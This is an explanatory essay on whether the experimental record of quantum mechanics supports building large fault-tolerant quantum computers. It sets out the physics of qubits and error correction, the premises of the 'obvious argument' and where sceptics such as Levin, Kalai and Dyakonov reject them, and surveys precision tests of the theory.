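# Does the experimental success of quantum mechanics predict that quantum computers can be built?

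## The question, the machine and the argument

Quantum mechanics is the branch of physics that describes matter and light at the scale of atoms and below. It took its modern form in the mid-1920s, and no experiment has contradicted it since. A quantum computer is a machine that would use quantum effects to do certain calculations far faster than any ordinary computer can. Laboratories and companies have built small ones, but nobody has yet built a large one that corrects its own errors as it runs. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) compares spending on the attempt to spending on the Manhattan Project.

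Supporters of quantum computing often argue that quantum mechanics has passed every test and implies that a quantum computer would work, so we can expect one to work. This argument goes from a fact about physics to a forecast about engineering, with several steps in between. Defining some terms will make those steps easier to see.

### What a quantum computer is

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. The basic unit of a quantum computer, the *qubit*, also has two basic states, 0 and 1, but it can be in a combination of them, called a *superposition*. In *When will we have a quantum computer?*, the physicist Mikhail Dyakonov (2019) uses the spin of an electron as the simplest example. A measurement along any axis finds the spin pointing either up or down. Before the measurement, its state is *a* times up plus *b* times down, where *a* and *b* are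 complex numbers with |*a*|² + |*b*|² = 1. These numbers are called *amplitudes*, and the squared size of each is the probability of its outcome. If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.8, the result is up 36% of the time and down 64% of the time. Popular writers often say that the qubit is in both states at once. Dyakonov compares this to saying that an arrow drawn at 45 degrees points along both axes, which is true in some sense but not very useful.

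Unlike ordinary probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. A *gate* is a controlled operation that changes the amplitudes of one or more qubits. A common one, the Hadamard gate, turns 0 into a superposition in which both amplitudes are 1/√2. It turns 1 into the same superposition with a minus sign on the second amplitude. Applying it twice to a qubit that starts in 0 gives two contributions to the outcome 1, +1/2 and −1/2. These cancel, so the qubit returns to 0 with certainty. By contrast, tossing a fair coin a second time never undoes the randomness of the first toss. Quantum algorithms depend on arranging such cancellations so that wrong answers become unlikely.

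Two qubits have four amplitudes, for the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose that 00 and 11 each have amplitude 1/√2 and the other two have amplitude 0. Each qubit alone then gives a random result, yet the two results always agree. No pair of separate states produces this. If the first qubit had amplitudes *a* and *b*, and the second *c* and *d*, the outcome 01 would have amplitude *ad*. That must be zero, so either *a* or *d* is zero, but then the amplitude of 00 (*ac*) or of 11 (*bd*) is zero too. Qubits whose joint state cannot be split into separate states are *entangled*, and this example is a Bell state. It can be made with a Hadamard gate on the first qubit, followed by a gate that flips the second qubit whenever the first is 1.

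Each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes. Fifty qubits have about 10¹⁵, and a thousand have roughly 10³⁰⁰, which Dyakonov compares with the 10⁸⁰ or so particles in the universe. Both the hoped-for power of quantum computers and much of the suspicion about them come from this growth.

Real gates sometimes fail. The *gate error rate* is the probability that one operation goes wrong, and *fidelity* is one minus that rate. *Quantum computing*, a November 2025 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives the specifications of Helios, a processor built by the company Quantinuum. Its 98 qubits are single charged atoms, and its two-qubit gates have a fidelity of 99.92%, or about one error in 1,250 operations. If the errors are independent, the chance of running 1,000 such gates without an error is 45%. For 10,000 gates the chance is about one in 3,000, and codebreaking takes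 far more gates than that.

Much of the trouble comes from *decoherence*, the loss of a superposition through contact with the surroundings. A photon that bounces off an atom and carries away information about the atom's state has the same effect as a measurement. Stray fields do harm too. An electron's spin turns about a million times a second in the Earth's magnetic field, so a slight uncontrolled change in the field soon spoils the relation between the two amplitudes.

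Ordinary computers can correct errors by repetition. They can store 0 as 000 and, if one copy flips, take a majority vote. Quantum computers need a less direct method, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state and measuring a qubit destroys its superposition. The physicist John Preskill (2026), in *Quantum error correction gets real*, describes a code that stores the information in a highly entangled state of many qubits, where local disturbances cannot reach it. The machine then measures only relations between the qubits, such as whether certain neighbours agree, which reveals the error without revealing the information. Each piece of hardware is a *physical qubit*, and the protected unit spread over many of them is a *logical qubit*. Aaronson said in *Quantum Computing*, a talk in September 2024, that a group at Google had encoded one logical qubit in about 100 physical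 ones that year. Samuel Jaques, who charts progress in the field, estimates that a long codebreaking run would need roughly 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit with the same type of code.

The gates and measurements that correct errors also introduce errors. *Fault tolerance* means computing on logical qubits so that the machine removes errors faster than they build up, even though every part of it sometimes fails. As a small example, *Fault-Tolerant Execution of Error-Corrected Quantum Algorithms* (Perlin, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports two complete algorithms run on Quantinuum processors using fault-tolerant components throughout.

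### Why people want one

The original motive for quantum computing was to simulate nature. The equation that governs chemistry and materials has been known for a century, but it is generally too complicated to solve for more than a few electrons, as Preskill recalls in *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (Quantum Frontiers, 2025). Each added particle multiplies the number of amplitudes that an ordinary computer would have to track. Yuri Manin suggested a quantum machine in rather vague form in 1980. Richard Feynman independently proposed one in 1981, arguing that a simulation of quantum systems should itself run on quantum parts, and called it "a wonderful problem, because it doesn't look so easy". David Deutsch formally described the universal quantum computer in 1985.

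Few people took an interest in quantum computers until 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor found a use for them outside physics. RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a reasonable time. Shor's algorithm would let a quantum computer do so in a number of steps that grows only as a modest power of the number of digits. It also solves the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main scheme in use. Much of the security of websites, email and banking rests on these two problems. Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026) reports that the US standards agency published replacement codes in 2024, that the government plans to complete the switch by 2035, and that Google aims to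 do so by 2029. These deadlines are one reason why forecasts about quantum computers matter outside physics.

Simulation and codebreaking remain the two main known uses of quantum computers. Aaronson's *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* (December 2025) adds only modest and probably slow gains in areas such as optimisation and machine learning. Even in simulation, a quantum computer would have to beat classical approximation methods that keep improving. A measurement yields a single outcome, so the machine can't find the right answer simply by trying every answer at once. An algorithm helps only where the problem has enough structure for the wrong answers to cancel.

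### Three claims that people run together

"Quantum computers are possible" can mean that the laws of physics allow the machine, that people can build it, or that people will build it by a given date. If the laws forbid it, nobody can build it on any budget. If the laws allow it, people may still fail to build it, or may take ten years or a hundred to succeed.

In *Quantum Computing Skeptics*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2024) writes that nobody knows whether building a useful quantum computer is hard like landing a person on the moon or hard like landing a person on the surface of the sun. Neither journey breaks the laws of motion, but people have managed only the first. Windows on Theory's *The different forms of quantum computing skepticism* considers the cost. If a qubit eventually costs $1,000, an arbitrary figure, a million-qubit machine will cost a billion dollars, and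 whether anyone pays for it will depend on economics and policy as well as science.

Aaronson has kept these claims apart more carefully than most. In 2006 he argued at length that he would be surprised if quantum computing were fundamentally impossible, and in the same post he wrote that he had no idea how far it would get in his lifetime. In *PHYS771 Lecture 14*, he complains of opponents who claim to be discussing what is possible in principle and then switch to what is possible in the next few years. When readers asked in 2025 why he had reversed himself, he replied that he had not. He said he had been confident of the basic theory for a quarter of a century, and had always professed not to know how many years quantum computers would take. He had changed his expectations because the hardware had changed.

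The mathematical question of whether quantum computers would outperform ordinary ones also gets mixed into the debate. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for an ordinary computer. Windows on Theory uses the name "Classicatopia" for an imaginary world in which quantum computers exist but have no great advantage, because somebody has found fast classical methods for everything they do. In that world, quantum computers would lose most of their purpose, but the argument that they can be built would be unaffected.

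### Which quantum computer?

None of the claims is definite until someone specifies the machine. Factoring 15, the easiest goal on the usual list, was achieved long ago if error correction is optional. Aaronson's *Quantum. Crypto. Things happen. I blog* describes one such experiment, by no means the first, which used five calcium ions to factor 15 into 3 × 5 with at least 90% confidence.

Factoring 15 with full fault tolerance is a much stricter test. In November 2025 Aaronson called it a "live possibility" that a fault-tolerant machine would run Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election, in 2028. The remark was widely repeated, partly in articles about threats to Bitcoin. When a reader asked what he meant, he said that factoring 15 would count, because progress after that should mostly be a matter of adding more logical qubits. Someone who doubts that claim about later progress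 could accept his forecast and still expect no codebreaking machine for decades.

Plans for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key, a number of 617 decimal digits, require thousands of logical qubits, while experiments to date have reached up to a few dozen (Katz and Kotler, 2026, *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation*). Aaronson's *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* reports a 2026 estimate of about 100,000 physical qubits for the same task. Elliptic-curve keys will probably be broken somewhat earlier, since they are usually only 256 bits long. The size of a machine for useful chemistry is harder to estimate, because it depends on the molecule and on how well classical methods handle it.

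Some devices sold as quantum computers fall outside this scale. Quantum annealers, which the company D-Wave pioneered, let a system of qubits settle towards a low-energy state instead of applying a programmed sequence of gates. They do not run Shor's algorithm or use the kind of error correction described above.

### The argument in five premises

In the 2006 post *Reasons to believe II*, Aaronson lists thirteen reasons for his view. The first, which he titles "The Obvious Argument", is a clear statement of the inference from quantum mechanics to quantum computers. It begins: "Quantum mechanics has been the foundation for all non-gravitational physics since 1926." Aaronson adds that people who bet on the theory going away have kept losing, and that nobody would have invented the laser or the transistor without taking it seriously. The model of computation that follows from quantum mechanics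 is the quantum computer.

As Aaronson uses it, this supports a limited conclusion, that a fundamental obstacle would be surprising. To get from the record of the theory to a working machine takes more, and the whole chain has five premises:

1. Quantum mechanics is accurate wherever physicists have tested it.
2. It also holds for the large entangled states that a quantum computer would use.
3. If it holds, and if noise is weak and local enough, then arbitrarily long quantum computations are possible.
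4. Real devices can have noise of that kind.
5. People can build a large enough machine at a bearable cost within a stated time.

Premise 2 goes beyond premise 1 because nobody has yet prepared states of the size and complexity that codebreaking needs. Aaronson's *Multilinear Formulas and Skepticism of Quantum Computing* (2003) takes seriously the question of how far to extrapolate from present experiments to conditions where the theory is untested.

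Premise 3 is a mathematical claim that rests on the threshold theorem, whose foundations were in place by late 1996. As the mathematician Gil Kalai summarises the theorem in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026), fault-tolerant computation is possible if the noise rate is below a certain positive constant and the noise is suitably local and only weakly correlated. Because the premise is conditional, it would be true even if every device were too noisy to meet these conditions. Premise 4 is the claim that the conditions can be met.

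The first three premises do not even establish that the laws of physics allow the machine, since some law might rule out the required kind of noise. Premise 4 covers that possibility, as well as the more ordinary one that good enough hardware is allowed but very hard to make. Premise 5 concerns the machine's size, price and date, and it can be true for a machine that factors 15 but false for one that breaks RSA.

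### Who denies which premise

Leonid Levin, a computer scientist at Boston University, rejects premise 2 in *The Tale of One-Way Functions* (2003). He argues that the amplitudes in a large quantum computer are so small that the equations would have to hold to hundreds of decimal places, while no physical law has been confirmed to much more than a dozen. He also has doubts about noise, which would count against premise 4, but he calls all such problems "peanuts" compared with the question of precision.

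't Hooft (2014), in *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, rejects premise 2 for a different reason. He thinks a classical, deterministic process at an extremely small scale underlies quantum mechanics and limits what any computer can do. He made a version of this prediction in *Quantum Gravity as a Dissipative Deterministic System* (1999). The 2014 version allows quantum computers vastly better than today's machines, but not ones that can factor numbers with millions of digits, unless somebody finds much better classical algorithms. If engineers succeed in building such a factoring machine, he writes, his theory is false. His prediction appears to allow a quantum computer to break a 617-digit RSA key, although Katz and Kotler calculate that even this would all but rule out theories of his type.

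Kalai objects to premise 4. He accepts the threshold theorem and calls it a landmark, but he conjectures that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, some of the noise affects both at once, at a rate that engineering cannot reduce. If he is right, the condition in premise 3 would never be met. His position is in one respect the most sweeping, because he expects even early milestones on the way to a superior quantum computer to be inherently impossible, whereas 't Hooft objects only to very large machines.

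Dyakonov denies premises 4 and 5. He argues that the theorem's assumptions about preparing, manipulating and measuring qubits can only be met approximately, and that nobody has established how much precision is enough. His long-standing answer to when a useful machine will arrive is "not in any foreseeable future", and his 2019 essay ends with "never!" He also comes close to questioning premise 3 in his earlier *Is Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation Really Possible?*, where he suspects that the theory assumes flawless components without anyone having noticed.

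For some of the computer scientists, a prior belief about computation matters as much as any detail of physics. The extended Church–Turing thesis holds that an ordinary computer can efficiently carry out any calculation that a physical system can carry out efficiently. A large quantum computer would very probably refute it. Ladha and colleagues note that Levin starts from the thesis and concludes that the machine is impossible, while Kalai starts from the machine's impossibility and concludes that the thesis holds. They also name Oded Goldreich among the prominent critics. Aaronson's lecture says that he and Levin both find it extravagant that describing 200 particles should take more bits than the universe has particles. This is again an objection to premise 2, and all of these critics accept premise 1.

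## What experiments have confirmed about quantum mechanics

The tests behind premise 1 differ widely in precision and in the size of the objects they use. One measures a single number to about thirteen digits, while another checks a rule only to within 1%. Some use one particle, and others use lumps of metal containing thousands of atoms. What each test implies for a quantum computer depends on which of the theory's assumptions it could have shown to be false.

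### The electron's magnetic moment

An electron acts like a tiny magnet. The simplest relativistic version of quantum mechanics predicts that this magnet's strength, called the magnetic moment, is exactly 1 Bohr magneton. The true value is about 0.1% higher because the electron interacts with its own electromagnetic field. Quantum electrodynamics (QED), the quantum theory of light and charged particles, predicts the size of this difference.

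Fan, Myers and colleagues measured the electron's magnetic moment using a single electron (*Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment*, 2022). They held the electron in a Penning trap, which confines a charged particle with magnetic and electric fields, and cooled the trap to a twentieth of a degree above absolute zero. The electron circled about 149 billion times a second, and its spin axis turned faster than that by about 173 million turns a second. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the amount by which the magnetic moment, in units called Bohr magnetons, exceeds 1. Both rates are proportional to the magnetic field, so their ratio does not depend on the field's strength. To find the exact rates, the team applied oscillating fields of slightly different frequencies and noted which ones made the electron jump between energy levels. The result was 1.00115965218059, with an uncertainty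 of 0.13 parts per trillion, which is equivalent to knowing the distance to the Moon to within a twentieth of a millimetre.

The predicted value is a sum, 1 + C₂(α/π) + C₄(α/π)² + C₆(α/π)³ and so on, plus small contributions from other particles and forces. α is the fine-structure constant, about 1/137, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. The first correction is α/2π, or 0.00116. Each further power of α/π is about 430 times smaller than the one before, but its coefficient is much harder to calculate. The fifth coefficient combines 12,672 terms, called Feynman diagrams. Two groups disagreed about the total for 6,354 of these, and *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment* (2024) attributes the disagreement to many tiny differences that added up. One group has since revised its figure, according to *The anomalous magnetic moment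 of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025). The disagreement shifted the prediction by only about 0.06 parts per trillion, less than half the uncertainty of the measurement.

A bigger problem is α, whose value the theory does not supply. It has to be measured another way, most accurately from how fast an atom recoils when it absorbs a photon. The two best results, from caesium in 2018 and rubidium in 2020, disagree by about 5.5 times their combined uncertainty. The measured magnetic moment is about 1.0 part per trillion below the prediction with the caesium value (*Probing a Light Scalar Boson with a few-MeV Proton Beam Deep Underground*, 2025) and about 0.3 parts per trillion above it with the rubidium value. Fan and colleagues therefore claim agreement only to about 0.7 parts per trillion, although their measurement would allow a much more precise test. The disagreement was still unresolved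 in August 2026, when *Technical Proposal for the Atom Interferometer CERN Experiment (AICE) Facility* (2026) proposed an independent measurement with strontium and ytterbium.

If the caesium value is right, few physicists would conclude that quantum mechanics had failed. They would probably look first for an unknown particle that shifts the electron's magnetic moment. The prediction combines the general rules of quantum mechanics with a specific list of particles and forces, so a discrepancy would not show which part was wrong. Bollinger, Heinzen and colleagues similarly argue in *Atomic Physics Tests of Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* that agreement with hydrogen's measured energy levels tests the general rules only as accurately as physicists know the forces in the atom. Agreement is easier to interpret than a discrepancy, because errors in the rules and in the list would have to cancel to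 twelve digits to produce it.

A measurement can also agree with theory to many digits while testing part of the theory much less precisely. Maisenbacher, Wirthl and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen*, measured the frequency of light that drives one transition in hydrogen. Their result, 730,690,248,610.79 kHz with an uncertainty of 0.48 kHz, matches the prediction to the last digit. This tests the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, to 0.7 parts per trillion. But the QED corrections specific to an electron bound in an atom make up only about a millionth of the frequency, so the experiment tests them to 0.5 parts per million.

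### Linearity

Some experiments test the general rules of quantum mechanics more directly. Under one of these rules, called linearity, each part of a superposition changes over time as though the other parts were absent, and the combined state is the sum of the results. The cancellations in quantum algorithms depend on linearity.

In 1989 the physicist Steven Weinberg worked out a version of quantum mechanics with a small nonlinear term of unknown size. Before then, experimenters had few consistent alternatives to test the standard theory against. Bollinger and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology looked for the term in beryllium ions. When an ion is in a superposition of two energy states, the relative phase of the two amplitudes changes at a certain frequency. In Weinberg's theory, unlike the standard theory, this frequency depends on how the superposition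 is divided between the states.

The team trapped between 5,000 and 10,000 ions and used a pair of states separated by a frequency of about 303 MHz. In some runs the ions had a 76% probability of being in one of the states, and in others 24%. After about 110 hours of data, the frequencies measured in the two kinds of run differed by 3.8 ± 8.3 millionths of a hertz, which is consistent with no difference. The team concluded that any nonlinear term is smaller than 4 parts in 10²⁷ of the energy that binds each particle in the beryllium nucleus. Relative to the 303 MHz frequency instead, the same limit is about 2 parts in 10¹⁴, a much larger fraction but still a very strict limit. Experiments with mercury, neon and hydrogen gave broadly similar limits.

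Nonlinearity also faces theoretical objections. Nicolas Gisin showed that Weinberg's theory, on the usual reading of quantum measurement, would allow signals faster than light. But *A Causal Framework for Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics* (2021) describes a kind of nonlinearity that avoids this. In such a theory, a charged particle responds slightly to the average electromagnetic field over all parts of a superposition, including parts that describe a different outcome. Ordinary spectroscopy is a poor test of this response, which, after a century of precise measurements, could still have been about 1% as strong as the particle's ordinary electromagnetic response.

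*Test of Causal Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics by Ramsey Interferometry* (2022) reports that a dedicated experiment on a trapped calcium ion then cut the limit to 5.4 parts per trillion. In *An Improved Bound on Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Melnychuk, Giaccone and colleagues (2024) lowered it to 1.15 parts per trillion. They measured a qubit in an equal superposition, switched on a powerful radio source if the result was 1, and looked for a signal with the source off if it was 0. A nonlinear theory of this kind predicts a faint signal from the outcome that did not happen, but they detected none. Still, a 1% departure from quantum mechanics could have gone unnoticed until somebody designed a test for it, even though the theory's other predictions were accurate to twelve digits.

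### The probability rule

Every readout of a quantum computer relies on Born's rule, that the probability of an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. If a photon can reach a detector by three paths with amplitudes *x*, *y* and *z*, the probability of detection is |*x* + *y* + *z*|². This expands into terms for single paths and pairs of paths, with no term that involves all three. The result with three paths open can therefore be calculated from the results with one and two open, which experimenters can check.

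Suppose each amplitude is 1, in arbitrary units. Squaring the total amplitude gives 9 for three open paths, 4 for each pair and 1 for each single path, so the sum is 9 − (3 × 4) + (3 × 1) = 0. With cubes instead of squares, the same sum would be 27 − (3 × 8) + (3 × 1) = 6.

Quantum mechanics predicts that interference arises only between pairs of paths. Sinha, Couteau and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Ruling out Multi-Order Interference in Quantum Mechanics* by sending light through three slits, which they opened and closed in all eight combinations. They calculated what was left after accounting for single slits and pairs of slits, then divided it by the size of the ordinary two-path interference. For single photons the ratio was 0.0064 ± 0.0120. After allowing for faults such as a mask opening that was 8 thousandths of a millimetre out of place, they concluded that any three-path interference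 was less than 1% of the two-path interference. Kauten, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining tight bounds on higher-order interferences with a 5-path interferometer*, reduced the uncertainty to about 2 parts in 1,000 with single photons and 3 parts in 100,000 with laser light. The laser result is more precise but is a less specific test of quantum mechanics, because classical wave optics also predicts no interference beyond pairs of paths.

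It is debatable which assumption these experiments isolate. According to *An atomic test of higher-order interference* (2019), some theories keep Born's rule but still allow three-path interference. The photon experiments also test one particle at a time, and *Many-particle interference to test Born's rule* (2018) proposes versions with several. Sadana, Maccone and Sinha ran a three-path test on two qubits of a commercial processor (*Quantum computers to test fundamental physics or viceversa*, 2021). They found nothing unexpected, though the processor's noise limited the accuracy.

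### Entanglement

In 1964 John Bell found a way to test a class of rival theories in which particles have definite properties before anyone measures them and no influence travels faster than light. Two people each receive one particle of a pair, choose at random between two measurements, and record +1 or −1. For each of the four combinations of choices, they work out the average product of their results. They add three of these averages and subtract the fourth to get *S*. In any theory of this class, *S* is at most 2, but quantum mechanics allows entangled particles to reach 2√2, about 2.83.

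Experimenters had measured values above 2 for decades, but each experiment left a loophole open. If a light signal can pass between the two sides during the measurement, one measurement might influence the other. If the detectors miss many particles, the ones they detect may be a biased sample. *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that closed both loopholes at once, using electron spins in two diamonds 1.28 km apart in Delft. Each spin emitted a photon towards a station between the diamonds, where a particular pattern of detections confirmed that the spins were entangled. This worked about six times in every billion attempts. Each side chose and completed its measurement within 4.27 microseconds, before light could travel from one to the other.

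The Delft team recorded 245 trials in 220 hours and found *S* = 2.42 ± 0.20. A theory of Bell's class would have at most a 3.9% chance of giving a result at least that extreme, which is modest evidence by the standards of physics. But according to *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016), two groups using photons confirmed the violation within three months. The Delft team also repeated its own experiment.

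A Bell test can be decisive against these rivals without testing quantum mechanics precisely. Hensen and colleagues expected a value of 2.30 ± 0.07 based on the known imperfections of their equipment, and their result agrees with that only to within about 8%. The result strongly supports the reality of entanglement between two particles, but the test would not reveal a small error in the theory's predictions for two particles, or even a large error in its predictions for a thousand.

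### Size

Other experimenters look for a size at which superposition fails. Some proposed theories add terms to the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. These terms hardly affect atoms but suppress superpositions of large objects. Experimenters can test these theories by making heavier and heavier particles interfere.

In *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated quantum interference in Vienna with clusters of sodium about 8 nanometres across. Each cluster contained more than 7,000 atoms and weighed about 170,000 dalton (a hydrogen atom weighs about 1). At a speed of 160 metres per second, the clusters had a quantum wavelength roughly the width of an atomic nucleus. They flew through three standing waves of ultraviolet light, which acted as gratings with a spacing of 133 nanometres.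 As the team moved the third grating sideways, the number of clusters that got through rose and fell in a regular pattern.

Particles on ordinary paths could cast a similar striped shadow, so the team also varied the power of the middle laser. After the team scaled the quantum and classical predictions by 0.78 to allow for vibration and other losses, the contrast of the stripes followed the quantum one and clearly departed from the classical one. Clusters of up to a million dalton gave even stronger stripes, but at that mass the two predictions coincide in this apparatus, so those stripes are not evidence for one over the other. The team calculates that slowing the clusters to about 25 metres per second would separate the predictions again. *Reflections on future problems in cluster science* (2026) still describes this mass range as a goal.

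The 2025 result beats the previous record by a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale of how strongly an experiment excludes the rival theories. In the quantum description, each cluster spreads over more than ten times its diameter. But only the position of the cluster as a whole is in superposition. Its 7,000 atoms travel together, so they are not comparable to 7,000 qubits that each have their own 0 and 1.

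### Working technology

Aaronson also cites lasers and transistors in his "Obvious Argument". In a laser, atoms release light in step as they drop between quantum energy levels. A transistor works because electrons in a crystal can have only energies within certain bands. An atomic clock keeps time by the frequency of the radiation that makes its atoms change state. Hangleiter (2020), in *Sampling and the complexity of nature*, adds superconductors and the specially prepared light in gravitational-wave detectors.

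These devices mainly add breadth and repetition to the experimental evidence. Billions of them work outside laboratories, in varied conditions, for people who have no interest in whether the theory is true. A mistake in one group's apparatus could not explain why they all work. It would be astonishing if quantum mechanics turned out to be badly wrong about the ordinary behaviour of atoms, light and solids.

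Technology is a poor test of the finer points of quantum mechanics, because engineers measure samples and adjust a design until it works, and those adjustments could hide a small error in the theory. Engineers can also design most of these devices on ordinary computers, often by treating each electron as moving independently in the average field of the others. Clocks are a partial exception, since they are also scientific instruments. Itano, Bergquist and colleagues (1993) describe in *Precise spectroscopy for fundamental physics* how they used clock techniques to test the linearity of quantum mechanics and other basic principles.

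### Accuracy and range

A theory can be extremely accurate under the conditions where people have tested it and still fail outside them. Newton's formula for kinetic energy, for example, is wrong by about half a part per trillion at the speed of an airliner, so an experiment as precise as the best comparison for the electron would not detect the error. At 90% of the speed of light, it is too low by a factor of three. In the Caltech magazine ENGenious, the computer scientist Leonard Schulman describes the theory of large quantum systems as an extrapolation from small ones and uses Newtonian mechanics as a warning.

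Measuring the electron's magnetic moment to twelve digits severely tests how QED describes electrons and light. Using one general model in which the electron has smaller parts, Fan and colleagues estimate that its radius is below 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres. The measurement hardly tests Born's rule, because the experimenters look for the frequency at which quantum jumps are most common, and a 1% error in the probabilities would change the height of that peak much more than its position. It also doesn't test entanglement between separate particles, because the trap holds only one electron.

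In *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?*, Aharonov and Vazirani (2012) rank experiments by complexity, which they measure by the effective dimension of the state, roughly the number of amplitudes needed to describe it. They argue that every precise confirmation of quantum mechanics has been of low complexity, and that many involve little more than a single particle. Even an experiment with many particles can have low complexity. In a Bose–Einstein condensate, for example, a great many very cold atoms share one state, so the whole cloud is effectively a two-state system.

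The classification fits the other tests too. The linearity experiment used thousands of beryllium ions, but each was in the same two-state superposition, so two amplitudes describe them all. A Bell pair has four amplitudes, and a photon in the five-path experiment has five. The sodium clusters need more, since position varies continuously, but the team could still calculate the expected pattern with a fairly short formula. QED calculations are complicated, but physicists have added up the 12,672 diagrams on ordinary computers. Nobody expects ordinary computers to be able to calculate the state of a large quantum computer.

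Aharonov and Vazirani propose testing physics in a new limit, that of high complexity, which they compare to very high energies or speeds close to that of light. Experiments on many-qubit processors have started to explore this limit, but their results are difficult to check.

Existing experiments still give premise 2 some indirect support. A rival theory would have to reproduce all of the results above and then depart from quantum mechanics for complex states, and physicists have found it hard to construct a consistent one. But this argument is about which theories are plausible, and it is weaker evidence than a measurement. On several of the scales in the table below, a large quantum computer would be less extreme than past experiments, and the exceptions all come from the number of amplitudes.

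| Test | What it varied | How far it went | A large quantum computer on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron's magnetic moment (Fan and colleagues) | Accuracy on one number | 0.13 parts per trillion measured; about 0.7 in the comparison with theory | Far less accurate: gates that fail about once in 1,000 operations, if error correction works |
| Linearity (Bollinger and colleagues) | Division of a superposition between two states | 76% and 24%, with a nonlinear term below about 6 millionths of a hertz | Division among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states or more |
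| Probability rule (Sinha and colleagues; Kauten and colleagues) | Number of interfering paths | Three, then five; single-photon uncertainty of about 1%, then 0.2% | Vastly more paths to a single outcome |
| Bell test (Hensen and colleagues) | Distance between two entangled particles | 1.28 km | Usually much shorter, within one machine |
| Matter waves (Pedalino and colleagues) | Mass of one object in superposition | About 170,000 dalton | Much lighter where each qubit is one atom, typically under 200 dalton |
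| All of the above | Number of amplitudes | Two to five in most cases; one position coordinate for the clusters | About 10³⁰⁰ for 1,000 qubits, and codebreaking needs more |

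## Whether the theory holds for large entangled states

If premise 2 is false, better hardware will not help, because qubits in large entangled states will stop following the equations that the algorithms rely on. The main doubts are about how many amplitudes these states have and how small each one is.

### Levin's objection

If a thousand qubits are in an equal superposition of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ outcomes, each outcome has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and an amplitude of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, which has zeros in its first 150 decimal places. Levin argues that a deviation from quantum mechanics too small for any experiment to have detected would be much larger than these amplitudes. He adds that the most basic laws of physics cannot all be correct to hundreds of decimal places, because they contradict one another at that precision.

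Levin compares Shor's algorithm with an earlier shortcut to factoring. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, proved that a computer could factor integers in a modest number of steps if each arithmetic operation counted as one step, however long the numbers in it. Repeated squaring soon produces extremely long numbers, and one operation on such a number can do the work of a vast number of ordinary operations. Cryptographers rejected this way of counting and kept RSA. Levin thinks that a quantum computer gets its power in a similar way, from an unlimited supply of digits that the count of steps ignores.

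### Why small errors stay small

The usual reply is that a quantum computer doesn't need those remote digits to be right. We can picture a state as an arrow of length 1 whose components are its amplitudes. A perfect gate rotates the arrow without changing its length. Because gates are linear, a perfect gate also preserves the length of the difference between two arrows, so two states that differ slightly before the gate differ by exactly the same amount afterwards.

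Suppose each real gate is slightly wrong, and let ε be the largest difference the error can make to any state. After one gate, the real state differs from the ideal one by at most ε. The second gate leaves the size of this difference unchanged and adds at most another ε, so after *T* gates the difference is at most *T*ε. After a thousand gates, each off by one part in a million, the final state is off by at most one part in a thousand, and the probability of any result is off by at most 0.001. If each gate doubled the existing difference instead, an error of one part in a million would ruin the state after about twenty gates.

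Under this bound, a machine that runs *T* gates needs each gate to be accurate to a small fraction of 1/*T*, however many qubits it has. In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, Shor counted precision as a resource alongside time and space. He wrote that, as far as anyone knew, materials and design rather than fundamental laws limited the achievable precision.

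Ordinary probabilities behave the same way. Any particular sequence of 1,000 coin flips has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, but nobody thinks probability theory needs checking to 301 decimal places before we can apply it to those flips. If the coin lands heads 50.0001% of the time, the probability of each sequence changes by at most about 0.2% of its value. When Aaronson used this comparison in his lecture, a listener objected that only one sequence happens, while all the amplitudes can affect the result by interfering. Aaronson agreed that the difference is real, but said that errors add in both cases because both theories are linear.

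Levin could still be right if errors in nature were of a different kind, such as the rounding of every amplitude to twelve decimal places. Every amplitude in the thousand-qubit example would then become zero. But so would every amplitude of a hundred photons polarised at 45 degrees, because each is 2⁻⁵⁰, and such light is easy to make. So small amplitudes cannot be the whole problem. The reply from linearity assumes that large states evolve linearly, which experimenters have tested precisely only on small systems. It shows that quantum mechanics does not need impossible precision, but not that quantum mechanics is true for large states.

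### The missing boundary

If quantum mechanics works for a beam of polarised photons but fails for a codebreaking machine, there must be a boundary between them, even if it is blurred. In *Multilinear Formulas and Skepticism of Quantum Computing*, Aaronson asks skeptics to say where it is. "Sure states" are those that laboratories have certainly produced, and "Shor states" are those that would suffice to factor, say, a 500-digit number. A "Sure/Shor separator" is a set of states that includes all the Sure states and none of the Shor states.

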